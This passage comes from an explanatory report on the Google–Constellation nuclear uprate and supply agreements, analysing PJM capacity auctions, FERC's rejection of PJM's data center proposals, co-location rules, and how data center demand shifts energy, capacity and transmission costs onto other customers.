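The 2,700 MW agreement adds no capacity, so its physical benefit depends on preventing plant closures, which have been a real danger. Three Mile Island Unit 1 closed in 2019 because it was losing money, and a Constellation official told the Miami Herald that the Illinois plants were "on the verge of shutting down" until the state stepped in.

Losing a reactor would also raise emissions. BIC Magazine's *Constellation, Meta sign 20-year nuclear energy deal* cites an estimate by the consulting firm Brattle that closing Clinton would add more than 34 million metric tons of carbon over 20 years. Clinton would produce about 182 million MWh over that period, so the estimate comes to 0.19 tons per MWh. That is about half the rate of an efficient gas plant, which suggests Brattle expected sources cleaner than gas to replace part of the output.

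The objection is that these reactors now make money. At early 2026 prices, a reactor earns nearly three times its operating costs. Constellation beat expectations in the third quarter and raised its annual targets, according to BFM Bourse's *Constellation Energy rassure sur les datacenters et relève ses prévisions*.

The agreement therefore mostly serves to protect against reactor closures after 2032, once the federal tax credit for existing reactors ends. It offers less protection than Amazon's contract at Calvert Cliffs, because Constellation could close a reactor and still supply Google from other plants.

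### How companies count clean electricity

Most companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose accounting rules call for reporting emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid, so Google's contracts barely affect it. In the market-based figure, a company can count the clean-energy attributes it has bought.

Under the current rules, which date from 2015, a company can match its electricity use with clean-energy purchases over a whole year. Suppose a data center uses 100 MW around the clock, or 2,400 MWh a day, and its owner buys the output of a solar farm that produces 300 MW for eight hours a day. The totals match, so the owner can report 100% clean power. But the solar farm runs for only eight of the 24 hours, so it covers 33% of the data center's use when matched hour by hour, and other plants supply the rest.

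In October 2025, the Protocol proposed requiring hourly matching with sources that could plausibly deliver power to the buyer's grid, with exemptions for smaller users. It planned to publish final rules in 2027, so annual matching remains the standard for now.

Google has matched its annual electricity use with renewable energy since 2017. In 2020 it set a harder goal: to run on carbon-free energy every hour, on every grid where it operates, by 2030. It reported reaching about 66% worldwide in 2024. Nuclear power counts toward this goal, and the uprates suit it well because they produce power day and night. They are also spread over 11 reactors, so a refueling outage at a typical one would remove only about 80 MW of the added power. But in the schedule used above, Constellation would finish more than half of the 890 MW after 2030, too late for Google's target.

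### Power from no particular plant

Google could count the 2,700 MW as clean only if it also receives the clean-energy attributes of carbon-free plants. Constellation also owns gas plants, so buying power from it doesn't by itself show that the power is carbon-free. The contract doesn't have to name a plant in advance, because Constellation could assign attributes from any of its reactors after they run. For hourly matching, the attributes would also need to show when each megawatt-hour was produced.

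This makes a large difference to Google's score. Its method counts the carbon-free power it has contracted for, then credits the rest of its use with the grid's average carbon-free share, which in PJM is roughly 40%. Suppose its data centers use 3,590 MW around the clock:

- The uprates average about 828 MW after outages, or 23% of the total.
- Without attributes, the other 77% gets the grid average and adds 31 points, for a score of 54%.
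- With nuclear attributes for all 2,700 MW, the score is about 99%.

The higher score would not make the grid cleaner if the reactors would have run anyway. Google would have bought a claim that another customer could have made, leaving that customer with a dirtier reported mix. But uprates add output, which can replace coal and gas power. If all 7.25 million MWh a year replaced gas power at 0.4 tons per MWh, emissions would be about 2.9 million tons a year lower than if the same data centers ran without the uprates.

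### Wind, solar and the case for firm power

Jennifer Walling, chief executive of the Illinois Environmental Council, told the Chicago Tribune, as quoted by Miller, that she was concerned about Google supporting nuclear and methane instead of wind and solar. The council generally opposes nuclear power, but it has backed packages that included both nuclear and renewables when the investment in renewables was larger.

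The reference to methane is about a gas plant in Decatur, Illinois. Google agreed in 2025 to buy most of the plant's output. The developers plan to capture about 90% of its carbon dioxide, which would address part of the objection but would not reduce emissions from producing and transporting the gas.

Google's reply is that uprates are "the fastest way to get new additional clean capacity online confidently and reliably", as Corio told The New York Times in a remark Miller also quotes. The Carnegie Endowment similarly says the industry is interested in nuclear power because it offers constant supply while letting companies keep their public climate commitments.

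The argument that uprates add power quickly is convincing when they are compared with new reactors, but weaker when they are compared with solar. Builders can finish a solar farm in a year or two once it has permission to connect to the grid, while the last uprates will take until 2032. However, getting that permission is often the slowest step for a new project, and existing nuclear sites have an advantage in that step.

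The reliability argument is better. Solar panels with the same annual output as the uprates might cut annual emissions by a similar amount, but they would produce nothing at night, when Google's data centers still need power. A buyer that cares only about annual emissions could reasonably agree with Walling, but one trying to match its electricity use with clean power every hour needs some firm supply or a lot of storage.

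### Why uprates can't replace new reactors

Even supporters of uprates don't claim they are enough. Kathleen Barron of Constellation told Congress that restarts and uprates are relatively quick and inexpensive, but that the company's biggest contribution would be relicensing its existing fleet, which preserves supply without increasing it.

Uprates are also small next to the national target. President Trump aims to raise US nuclear capacity from 100 GW to 400 GW by 2050. The Google uprates would provide 0.3% of that increase, and uprates at all US reactors would provide less than 3%, even at the highest estimate of 8 GW.

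New reactors would add more power than uprates, but later. In June 2026, the Department of Energy offered $17.5 billion in conditional loan guarantees for parts for 10 large Westinghouse reactors, according to S&P Global (2026). The reactors would together supply about 11,000 MW, more than twice Fidlow's estimate for all remaining US uprates. They could start running in the mid-2030s, a few years after Constellation is due to finish its work for Google.

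## PJM's capacity shortage and the proposal that data centers bring their own power

Google and Constellation call their agreement a response to PJM's "bring your own power" proposal, according to The Express Tribune. Under the proposal, a new data center would have to bring new supply or be among the first customers to lose power in a shortage. PJM developed it as its capacity auctions began to secure less capacity than the grid needs. Three days after Google's announcement, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets, rejected most of the plan.

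### How a capacity auction sets a price

PJM first forecasts the highest demand of the year it is buying for. It adds a reserve to cover breakdowns and extreme weather, then adjusts the total for the reliability of the region's plants. For 2028–29, the figures in PJM's auction report give roughly:

166,000 MW forecast peak × 1.20 for the reserve × 0.783 for reliability ≈ 156,000 MW

The result is the reliability requirement. It is lower than the forecast peak because it counts only each plant's reliability credit, the part of its rated capacity that PJM expects to be available when the grid is closest to running short. The region needs about 199,000 MW of plants to get 156,000 MW of credit.

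PJM has recently credited reactors with about 95% of their rated capacity and solar farms with about 10%, since many of the hours with the highest risk of a shortage are on dark winter mornings and evenings. At 95%, Google's 890 MW of uprates would count as about 845 MW.

PJM can buy somewhat more or less capacity than the requirement, depending on the price. It sets a sloping demand curve in advance, with higher prices when capacity is scarce and lower prices when it is plentiful. As in the energy market, PJM ranks owners' offers from cheapest to most expensive and pays every accepted plant the same price. That price is set where the ranked offers meet the demand curve, up to a cap.

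Suppose a small grid has a requirement of 1,000 MW. On its demand curve, the price is $200 per MW-day at exactly that amount. The price rises by $5 for each megawatt of shortage, up to a cap of $325, and falls by $5 for each extra megawatt. Owners offer 300 MW of nuclear at $0, 500 MW of gas at $50, 180 MW of coal at $120 and 40 MW from an old oil plant at $180. All the megawatt figures are reliability credit.

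| Requirement | Capacity bought | Price per MW-day | Shortfall | Total cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 1,004 MW | $180 | None | $180,720 |
| 1,030 MW, after a data center opens | 1,020 MW | $250 | 10 MW | $255,000 |
| 1,060 MW, after a second one opens | 1,020 MW | $325 (cap) | 40 MW | $331,500 |

The first data center raises the requirement by 3% and the price by 39%. If customers share the cost in proportion to their demand, the data center pays about $7,400 a day, and everyone else together pays about $66,900 more than before. The price rises so much because the grid has run out of plants to buy. In the last row, the curve would have set a price of $400 without the cap, so the cap saves customers money, but it does not help fill the 40 MW gap.

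### Auction prices since 2024

| Auction held | Delivery year, from June | Price per MW-day | Reserve bought (target) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2025–26 | $269.92 | 18.5% (17.8%) | None |
| July 2025 | 2026–27 | $329.17 | 18.9% (18.6%) | None, or about 210 MW |
| December 2025 | 2027–28 | $333.44 | 14.9% (20.0%) | 6,517 MW |
| July 2026 | 2028–29 | $325.00 | 14.7% (20.0%) | 6,831 MW |

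The two entries for 2026–27 reflect a disagreement between PJM and its market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, over whether there was a shortfall. Utility Dive reports that the monitor found a gap of about 210 MW, while PJM describes the December 2025 auction as the first to miss the requirement since the auctions began in 2007.

鲍, crediting Reuters, writes that prices have risen more than elevenfold since 2024. This is correct if it compares the latest price, $325, with the $28.92 that applied from June 2024 to May 2025, an 11.2-fold increase. But PJM set the $28.92 price in an auction before 2024, and the latest price is only 20% higher than the one set in the first auction held in 2024. The $28.92 price was also unusually low. The latest price is about twice the $164.77 that applied a decade earlier, in 2018–19.

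The last three auctions all ended at the price cap. The price fell slightly in July 2026 because the cap was 2.5% lower, which doesn't mean the shortage eased. Owners offered another 1,277 MW at prices above the cap, which PJM couldn't accept. Even with that capacity, PJM would have been about 5,550 MW short.

Part of the shortfall comes from the higher reserve target. If the target had stayed at 18.6%, the latest requirement would have been roughly 1,800 MW lower. Demand growth is the larger long-term problem. PJM expects summer peak demand to grow by 3.6% a year over the next decade, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*, compared with 0.3% a year in its 2021 forecast.

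Supply is growing slowly by comparison. The July auction bought only 525 MW from new plants and uprates, 208 MW of it from uprates. Google's uprates would provide about four times as much, though over several years, and would cover an eighth of the shortfall. The shortfall doesn't make blackouts certain, but PJM (2026) says it would operate with smaller reserves and more risk than its standard of one shortage event in ten years allows.

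### What PJM proposed

PJM's board took up the idea in January 2026, alongside principles from the White House and the region's governors. It first called the plan "connect and manage" because data centers could connect to the grid before there was enough capacity for them. PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026) renamed it Interim Resource Adequacy Service, explaining that the plan governed service during shortages and left connection rules to other proceedings.

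Under the plan PJM filed with FERC on 13 August, a new data center could either bring enough new capacity for its own needs or take the interim service and accept earlier power cuts. The threshold was 50 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. In a June order about connecting large customers, FERC (2026) had suggested the same threshold for a new customer at a single site.

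PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026), a July summary, treats data centers in service before June 2027 as existing customers. They would have to register but would not face the new requirement. PJM (2026) also excluded areas where utilities arrange their own capacity instead of using the auction.

A data center could cover part of its demand. At the ratio PJM used for 2028–29, a 500 MW data center needs about 470 MW of reliability credit. If it brought 300 MW of credit, about 180 MW of its demand would remain on interim service.

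When reserves ran low, PJM would tell local utilities to reduce that uncovered demand or move it to another source, such as the data center's backup generators. This would happen before any cuts to households, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities. Patel (2026) reports in *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* that it would even happen before PJM called on customers already paid to reduce their use. A data center with good backup power might accept this for a few hours a year, but one without it would have to shut down computing work at short notice.

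### FERC's rejection of the plan

FERC rejected both the interim service and the bring-your-own-capacity rules on 9 October. According to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, it did so because the plan intruded on state authority and appeared to discriminate among customers.

The plan raised an objection about state authority because it would have required utilities to cut power to particular retail customers, and states, not FERC, oversee the service that local utilities provide to homes and businesses. It also raised a concern about discrimination because two data centers with identical demand could have received different service if only one had arranged new supply.

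Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) reports that FERC kept two small pieces of the plan. In November, PJM proposed studying large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). That could speed up connections and reveal shortages earlier, but it wouldn't restore the rejected rules.

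As of early December 2026, PJM therefore has no approved rule that makes a new data center bring its own capacity or accept earlier cuts. States can still set such conditions for the utilities they regulate, and PJM can submit another version. The companies signed their agreement when the rule was a serious possibility, so it may have influenced them even though it never took effect.

### Whether the Google contracts would have qualified

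The uprates probably would have qualified as new capacity. In its auction reports, PJM counts uprates to existing plants as additions to supply, as it does new plants. With 845 MW of reliability credit, the uprates together could cover about 900 MW of data center demand.

But under PJM's July framework, a data center with a contract for new capacity would have stayed on interim service until that capacity was running. In the earlier example, Google's new demand reaches 900 MW by the end of 2028, when only about 80 MW of uprates is running, so more than nine-tenths of that demand would still have faced early cuts.

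Google would also have needed to buy the uprates' capacity, not just their energy, and the companies haven't said whether the contract includes both.

The 2,700 MW supply agreement almost certainly would not have qualified because, as the companies describe it, it adds no capacity. But Google would not have needed to cover demand at data centers that were already open, which might use some of the 2,700 MW.

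So only about a quarter of the 3,590 MW looks like a response to the proposal. The supply agreement may still protect Google from high capacity prices. If the agreement includes enough capacity for 2,700 MW of demand, Google would avoid about $300 million a year in auction charges at the latest price, but it would pay Constellation for that capacity instead.

According to 鲍, the companies also presented the deal as a model for how technology companies could add supply without a government mandate. The uprates support that argument because no rule required Google to buy them. The supply agreement is weaker evidence because other buyers could copy it without adding any supply.

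### A special purchase of new capacity

PJM also wants to buy capacity outside its regular auctions, through a one-time Reliability Backstop Procurement. Its existing rules require a backstop auction after three consecutive auctions fall more than one percentage point below the reserve target. Two had done so by July 2026, and PJM decided not to wait for a third.

The original target was 6,800 MW, almost the entire shortfall. PJM planned to accept offers from 30 September to 21 October, but FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about how PJM would divide the cost, according to *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026). PJM postponed the purchase and filed an amended version on 29 October. It now plans to open bidding on 1 March 2027 and name the winners on 10 May, according to *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart* (Marcellus Drilling News,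 2026).

The purchase could also shrink to 630 MW because utilities have lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers, according to Jefferies analysts cited in Howland's *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). If that estimate is right, about nine-tenths of the original target depended on demand that utilities no longer expect, at least on the original schedule.

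This makes the value of Google's uprates harder to judge. Their 845 MW of credit would meet an eighth of the original target but exceed the reduced one. Most of it would arrive too late for the 2028–29 shortage. Constellation also couldn't sell the same capacity both to Google and in the backstop procurement.

PJM has also tried to encourage private contracts. In June 2026 it began matching large customers with developers of new generation, storage and demand response, while leaving companies free to make their own arrangements. Glen Thomas, president of the PJM Power Providers Group, which represents plant owners, argues that developers need such contracts. In *In PJM, power developers are ready to build* (2026), he writes that more than 55,000 MW of projects have cleared PJM's connection process but still need customers or transmission lines.

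That is nominally about eight times the July shortfall. The reliability credit would be much smaller if many of the projects are solar farms, and some will never find financing. But Thomas's account fits Constellation's experience, since the company had identified uprates years before it found buyers for them.

### Data centers connected directly to power plants

A data center can also sit beside a power plant and take electricity before it reaches the shared grid, which is called co-location. Amazon's original project at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was the main test of this arrangement. FERC accepted 300 MW of data center demand there in 2023. PJM then asked to raise the limit to 480 MW, using nonstandard terms in the plant's connection agreement.

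FERC refused in November 2024 because PJM hadn't met the "high burden" of justifying those terms, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Rejects Co-Located Load Increase Proposal at Nuclear Facility* (2024). The decision left other projects without clear rules, though it did not ban co-location. Developers had asked PJM to study nearly 8,500 MW of similar connections at existing plants, according to POWER Magazine. PJM said it preferred to treat these data centers as ordinary grid customers, which would make planning and cost sharing easier.

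The market monitor also opposed the Susquehanna expansion. According to Energy Central's *FERC dumps PJM data center-nuclear plant co-location plan*, it argued that the main benefit of co-location was avoiding regulation and charges for transmission and distribution. A co-located data center might still depend on the grid when the reactor shut down for refueling, so other customers could pay for lines that also served as its backup.

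In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to write clearer rules and offer three new transmission services:

- Interim service lets a data center connect before grid upgrades are finished, but PJM can interrupt its supply.
- Firm contract service guarantees a fixed maximum amount of grid power, with the nearby plant supplying the rest.
- Non-firm contract service provides grid power only when the system has room for it.

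An existing plant also can't withdraw capacity from the grid until the upgrades needed to keep the system reliable are in service. The plant's owner has to pay for those upgrades, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. FERC set detailed terms for the new services in June 2026. It also set a 50 MW limit on the demand that a customer can subtract from its transmission bill by using on-site generation, according to the National Law Review.

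Google's contracts avoid these rules because Constellation will keep sending all the reactors' output to the grid. The data centers will take power as ordinary customers and pay the usual transmission charges. Constellation doesn't have to negotiate a private connection or pay for upgrades to replace reactor output taken off the grid.

Grid delivery doesn't solve the capacity shortage, however. If a new 1,000 MW data center takes power directly from a reactor, the grid loses 1,000 MW of supply. If it opens elsewhere and buys the same output over the grid, demand rises by 1,000 MW, which leaves other customers with roughly the same gap.

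### The dispute over whether data centers should wait

The market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, wants a stricter approach than PJM's. In a November 2025 complaint, it blamed data center growth for the high prices and tight supply and asked FERC to confirm that PJM could make large customers wait to connect until PJM could serve them reliably (Monitoring Analytics, 2025). The Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate (2026) supported the complaint, arguing that PJM already had the authority to control these connections and had failed to use it.

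PJM, the Data Center Coalition and Thomas's group of plant owners all opposed the complaint, according to Particle.news' *PJM and Data Center Groups Ask FERC To Toss Market Monitor's Large‑Load*. RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint* reports that FERC rejected it and pointed to other cases about the same problems, including PJM's forthcoming plan to let data centers connect but face earlier power cuts. FERC later rejected most of that plan too.

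The monitor's approach would protect existing customers more reliably, because a data center that hasn't connected can't add to demand. But it could delay projects whose developers would have accepted a few hours of interruptions a year. PJM's approach would have let those projects open sooner, provided that utilities could cut their power when necessary.

States don't all want the same solution. The region's governors worked with PJM on the price cap, while Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, asked FERC in the Susquehanna case to preserve the state's own policy choices. Consumer advocates are now focused on the next auction, for 2029–30, which PJM scheduled for December 2026. In *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), the Maryland Office of People's Counsel asked PJM in August to prevent excessive prices. The office noted that PJM was introducing stricter checks on data center forecasts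 and that local approvals were becoming harder to get.

In November the market monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay the auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily. The price cap also applies to this auction, but a lower forecast could bring the price below it.

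Owners of existing plants, including Constellation, benefit from higher capacity prices. For a company with 20,000 MW of reliability credit and no fixed-price contracts, a price drop of $100 per MW-day would reduce revenue by $730 million a year.

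## Who pays

Corio wrote in the announcement of the uprates that "other grid customers bear none of the associated costs". Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, called the arrangement "funded by private entities" in a Reuters report that Miller quotes. Both statements are largely right about the work at the reactors, but they are much weaker if the costs include those of Google's new data centers, whose demand affects what everyone on the PJM grid pays.

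| Cost | Who pays first | Who pays in the end | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprates | Constellation | Google through its contract, or Constellation's shareholders if costs overrun | Strong on merchant plants, but the contract is unpublished |
| Tax credits | US Treasury | Taxpayers | Clear in law, but the amount claimed is unknown |
| Energy prices | Retail suppliers | Nearly all customers | Depends on how much demand Google adds |
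| Capacity prices | Retail suppliers | Nearly all customers | Market monitor's estimates |
| Transmission | Owners of the lines | Customers across PJM | Disputed before federal regulators |
| Backup during outages | Google or Constellation | Mostly the same companies | Contract unpublished, but shared reserve costs are small |

### The uprates and the tax credits

Google's claim is strongest for the $4.3 billion construction cost. The reactors are merchant plants, so regulated household rates cannot include that cost or any overrun.

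Taxpayers contribute through the federal production credit. If all the new output earns it, the credit will cost the Treasury about $218 million a year for ten years, or less than $2 a year per American household. Taxpayers would also carry some risk on the proposed federal loan. Google's statement covers "grid customers", not taxpayers, though the two groups largely overlap.

### How the deal can lower or raise everyone's prices

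Google can affect what other buyers pay for power even if it pays for the uprates, because PJM's energy market charges every buyer at a given place the same price. Google is adding both new supply, which lowers that price, and new demand, which raises it.

The example below compares two levels of new Google demand. The lower one, 600 MW, is the smaller estimate of what Google's announced spending in the region would build. The higher one, 2,400 MW, assumes that a third of Google's existing data center demand was in PJM and that the rest of the contracted power is for growth. The other assumptions are:

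- PJM's customers use 821 million MWh a year, the total of the monthly figures for July 2025 to June 2026 in Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). The energy price is $72.54 per MWh before any of the changes below.
- The uprates produce 828 MW on average and count as 845 MW of capacity.
- The data centers run around the clock, and each megawatt of demand requires 0.94 MW of capacity.
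- A 1% change in demand, after subtracting the new supply, changes the energy price by 1%.
- No other company builds or closes anything in response.

| | Uprates alone | Uprates and 600 MW of demand | Uprates and 2,400 MW of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in net demand | −828 MW | −228 MW | +1,572 MW |
| Change in energy price per MWh | −$0.64 | −$0.18 | +$1.22 |
| Change in other customers' energy costs | −$526 million a year | −$145 million a year | +$1.0 billion a year |
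| Capacity shortfall, now 6,831 MW | 5,986 MW | 6,550 MW | 8,242 MW |

Other customers pay slightly less for energy at the lower level of demand, but an average home pays about $13 more a year at the higher level. Customers break even at 828 MW of new demand. These results depend heavily on the fourth assumption. When the grid is short of power, prices can rise several times faster than demand, so both the savings and the added costs could be much larger.

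The capacity price doesn't change in this example because it is already at its cap, so a larger shortfall increases risk instead of the price. Without a binding cap, even small price increases would be expensive. The latest auction cost $16.4 billion at $325 per MW-day, so each $10 change in the price changes the total by about $505 million a year.

Whether Google pays its own way depends on what the agreement is compared with. Google could argue that its data centers would have come to PJM anyway, so the fair comparison is between data centers with the uprates and data centers without them. On that basis, the contract saves other customers about $526 million a year. This supports Corio's claim of cost savings for the system, at least for the part of the 890 MW that Constellation would not have built without the contract. A critic would compare the whole arrangement with a grid that has neither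 the uprates nor the data centers, and would find a cost of about $1 billion.

### The market monitor's estimate

Monitoring Analytics has made the most detailed estimate of what data centers add to capacity costs. It attributes to data centers $6.3 billion (38.2%) of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July 2026 auction, and $29.4 billion (46.2%) of the total over the last four auctions.

The method is a before-and-after calculation. As Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) describes it, the firm compares the auction's actual results with a second run that leaves data center demand out of the forecast. The difference in total charges is the amount it attributes to data centers. The forecasts behind the auctions have grown quickly:

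| Delivery year | Data center demand in the forecast | Part above what the base forecast already included |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 7,927 MW | 4,654 MW |
| 2026–27 | 11,993 MW | 7,892 MW |
| 2027–28 | 17,071 MW | 13,018 MW |
| 2028–29 | 21,470 MW | 16,436 MW |

Data centers pay for capacity too, so other customers won't bear all of the $6.3 billion. If all 21,470 MW of data center demand is running in 2028–29 and data centers pay the auction price for it, they will cover roughly $2.4 billion. That leaves about $3.9 billion for everyone else, or very roughly $50 a year for an average home. If data center demand is only the 8,170 MW that utilities recorded in July 2025, data centers will pay about $0.9 billion and other customers the remaining $5.4 billion.

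Customers are already paying for the earlier auctions. Utility Dive reports that data centers added $10.48 per MWh, or 9%, to the wholesale cost of power from January through July 2026. That figure counts only capacity and excludes any effect on energy prices or transmission.

Much of the effect comes from data centers that don't exist yet. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) reports the monitor's finding that forecasts of future data centers raised capacity prices in the December 2025 auction by 61%, while existing and committed ones raised them by 4%. Three auctions cost $47 billion in total, and the monitor attributed $23.1 billion of that to data centers of all kinds. The association's headline wrongly attributes the full $47 billion to unbuilt data centers.

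The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, says its members are committed to paying the full cost of their service. That doesn't answer the monitor's point, because a data center can pay every charge on its bill and still raise the price for its neighbors.

A better objection is that a second run with less demand but the same power plants assumes owners would have kept all those plants open at much lower prices. Some would probably have closed, which would have pushed the price back up. The estimate is therefore probably too high as a comparison with a market without data centers, although it's a fair measure of their effect on a single auction.

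The price cap hides part of data centers' effect on capacity costs. The monitor estimated that the December 2025 auction would have cost another $9.9 billion without the cap, according to Utility Dive. However, the monitor doesn't attribute the whole rise in capacity costs since 2024 to data centers.

PJM defends keeping data centers in the regular auction by arguing that high prices encourage companies to build new plants. Charkoudian (2026), a Maryland state delegate, calls that a "false premise" because plants take so long to come online that customers pay high prices for years first. She expects private deals with data centers to bring more new supply. The Google uprates fit that prediction fairly well.

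### When large customers lower rates

Other research has found that growing demand can reduce rates, because much of a utility's cost is fixed and can be spread over more sales. Suppose a utility has $1 billion of costs and sells 10 million MWh, for an average of $100 per MWh. A data center then buys another million MWh. If serving it costs $50 million, the average falls to about $95. If serving it costs $150 million, the average rises to about $105.

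Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller increases in retail prices. In a 2025 study that Amazon paid for, the consulting firm E3 found that the Amazon data centers it examined brought utilities more revenue than they cost to serve. Virginia's legislative auditor found in December 2024 that data centers there were covering their current costs, but that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040.

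The Union of Concerned Scientists estimated in 2025 that utilities in seven PJM states had passed more than $4 billion in transmission costs on to other customers. The costs were for projects approved in 2024 that connected data centers to the grid.

These findings are compatible because the effect of a new customer depends on whether the grid has spare capacity. When a grid has spare plants and lines, as much of the country did until recently, new customers can share the fixed costs. PJM no longer has spare capacity, so a new customer there requires expensive new supply and raises the price of existing supply. The national results for 2019 to 2024 are thus a poor guide to how Google's data centers will affect bills in PJM in 2030.

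### Transmission lines

Under Google's contracts, its data centers will draw power from the shared grid, so they will pay ordinary transmission charges. At the early 2026 average of $19.88 per MWh, 2,400 MW of round-the-clock demand would contribute about $418 million a year. Other customers gain if the new lines these data centers require cost less than that, and lose if they cost more.

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents residential customers, argues that households in the state are already worse off. According to its *OPC complaint challenges PJM cost rules*, PJM has approved $22 billion of regional transmission projects over three years, mostly to meet data center demand, and assigned $2 billion of the cost to Maryland. The office expects this to add $1.6 billion to Maryland bills over ten years, including about $345 for the average residential customer.

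PJM spreads half the cost of the highest-voltage lines across the whole region according to each zone's share of demand, and assigns the other half by estimating whose power will flow over the line. If a $1 billion line were built for data centers in Virginia, a zone with 5% of PJM's demand would pay $25 million toward the first half alone, even if it had no new data centers.

If the whole $22 billion raises bills at the same rate as Maryland's share, it will add about $1.76 billion a year. Roughly 10,100 MW of new data centers would cover that if they ran constantly and paid the average transmission rate. PJM forecasts more than that, so data centers could cover the cost of the lines across the region if most of them are built. But a Virginia data center's payments mainly support the lines in its own zone, so they do little to lower a Baltimore household's bill.

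Federal regulators have acknowledged a problem but have not decided who should pay. On June 18, FERC told PJM to justify or change its rules. One issue was the lack of a standard agreement making large customers bear the costs and risks of the network upgrades they need, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026).

Advocates from five states objected that the order didn't address how PJM divides the cost of these upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). David Lapp, who heads the Maryland office, told Inside Climate News that the order covers only future costs, while the state's complaint also seeks relief from costs PJM has already assigned. Most of the assigned costs haven't reached customers' bills yet.

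### Backup during outages

When one of the 11 reactors shuts down, Google or Constellation pays for most of the replacement power, depending on the contract. Other customers also pay a little, because losing a cheap source of power raises the market price slightly. A sudden shutdown in winter costs the most. PJM's average energy cost reached $155 per MWh in January 2026, more than three times the March figure.

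PJM also pays some plants to stand ready in case a large generator fails. The three main kinds of reserve cost about $83 million in the first half of 2026, or 0.2% of the total cost of wholesale power, according to Monitoring Analytics. Adding 80 MW to a 1,100 MW reactor means slightly more power to replace if it fails, but the added cost to customers should be very small.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

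Google had promised to protect other customers seven months before the Constellation deal. On 4 March 2026 it signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the companies agreed to:

- build, bring or buy new supply for their new demand
- pay for all the grid upgrades their data centers require
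- negotiate separate rates, and pay for the power and equipment built for them whether they use it or not
- hire and train local workers
- help grid operators in emergencies, including by making backup generators available where possible

Google's president, Ruth Porat, said the pledge affirmed the company's "long-held commitment to protect energy affordability", according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026).

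The promises have no legal force. The president's proclamation (Federal Register, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, 2026) calls them national policy but includes no penalties, reporting requirements or inspector. POWER Magazine also notes the lack of binding enforcement. A similar bill, which a House committee passed unanimously in July according to the Missoula Current, could eventually put some of the promises into law.

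The president expanded the pledge that month to 55 utilities, 106 energy cooperatives, 28 data center developers and 23 governors, all Republicans, according to NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*. The four states with plants in the Google and Amazon deals (Illinois, Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland) have Democratic governors, so none of those governors joined.

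The Google agreement only partly meets the first promise. The pledge calls for supply from "new or otherwise additive power plants", and the uprates qualify to the extent that they wouldn't have happened without Google. The 2,700 MW supply agreement doesn't qualify, because it adds no capacity. Google could still keep its promise if that power is for data centers that were already running, or if it buys more new supply elsewhere.

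Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that no company can keep the pledge in PJM under the current rules, because data centers in the regular auction raise the price for everyone. He wants large customers to arrange their own generation. PJM would hold a separate auction for the rest, with 15-year contracts, so that data centers would pay for the capacity they need.

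That would address capacity costs more directly than a voluntary promise can. It would also make the uprates more valuable to Google, since each megawatt of capacity it had already arranged would be one fewer to buy in an expensive auction. Two days after the Google announcement, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) similarly urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure that serve them.

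### Special tariffs in four states

States can make some of these promises binding through utility tariffs. A large-customer tariff usually requires a long contract, a deposit or other financial guarantee, and a minimum payment. If a data center reserves 500 MW but uses only 200 MW, an 80% minimum makes it pay for 400 MW of grid service.

The four states have taken different approaches:

- **Illinois:** ComEd, the utility for the Chicago area, has relied on agreements in which a large customer guarantees a minimum amount of transmission revenue and makes up any shortfall.
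- **Pennsylvania:** The state's utility commission proposed a model tariff in November 2025, aimed at customers of 50 MW or more. It was guidance that utilities could adopt, not a requirement.
- **New Jersey:** Lawmakers took up a bill in 2025 to have the state's regulator develop a tariff for large data centers.
- **Maryland:** A 2025 law told utilities to file separate rates for customers of at least 100 MW that use power steadily.

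Minimum payments also discourage speculative requests. After Ohio approved a strict tariff for AEP Ohio's data center customers in 2025, requests for service fell from about 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW.

These tariffs mostly protect customers from paying for substations and local lines. They can't do much about wholesale prices in states where the utility doesn't own power plants. They also apply only within one state. Charkoudian points out that customers in a state with good protections still pay higher regional prices if neighboring states have none, and the Maryland Office of People's Counsel makes the same objection about transmission. PJM has nevertheless left much of the protection of customers to the states. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM said its plan for a special purchase of capacity would succeed only if states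 protected retail customers from cost shifts.

### The subsidies that customers already paid

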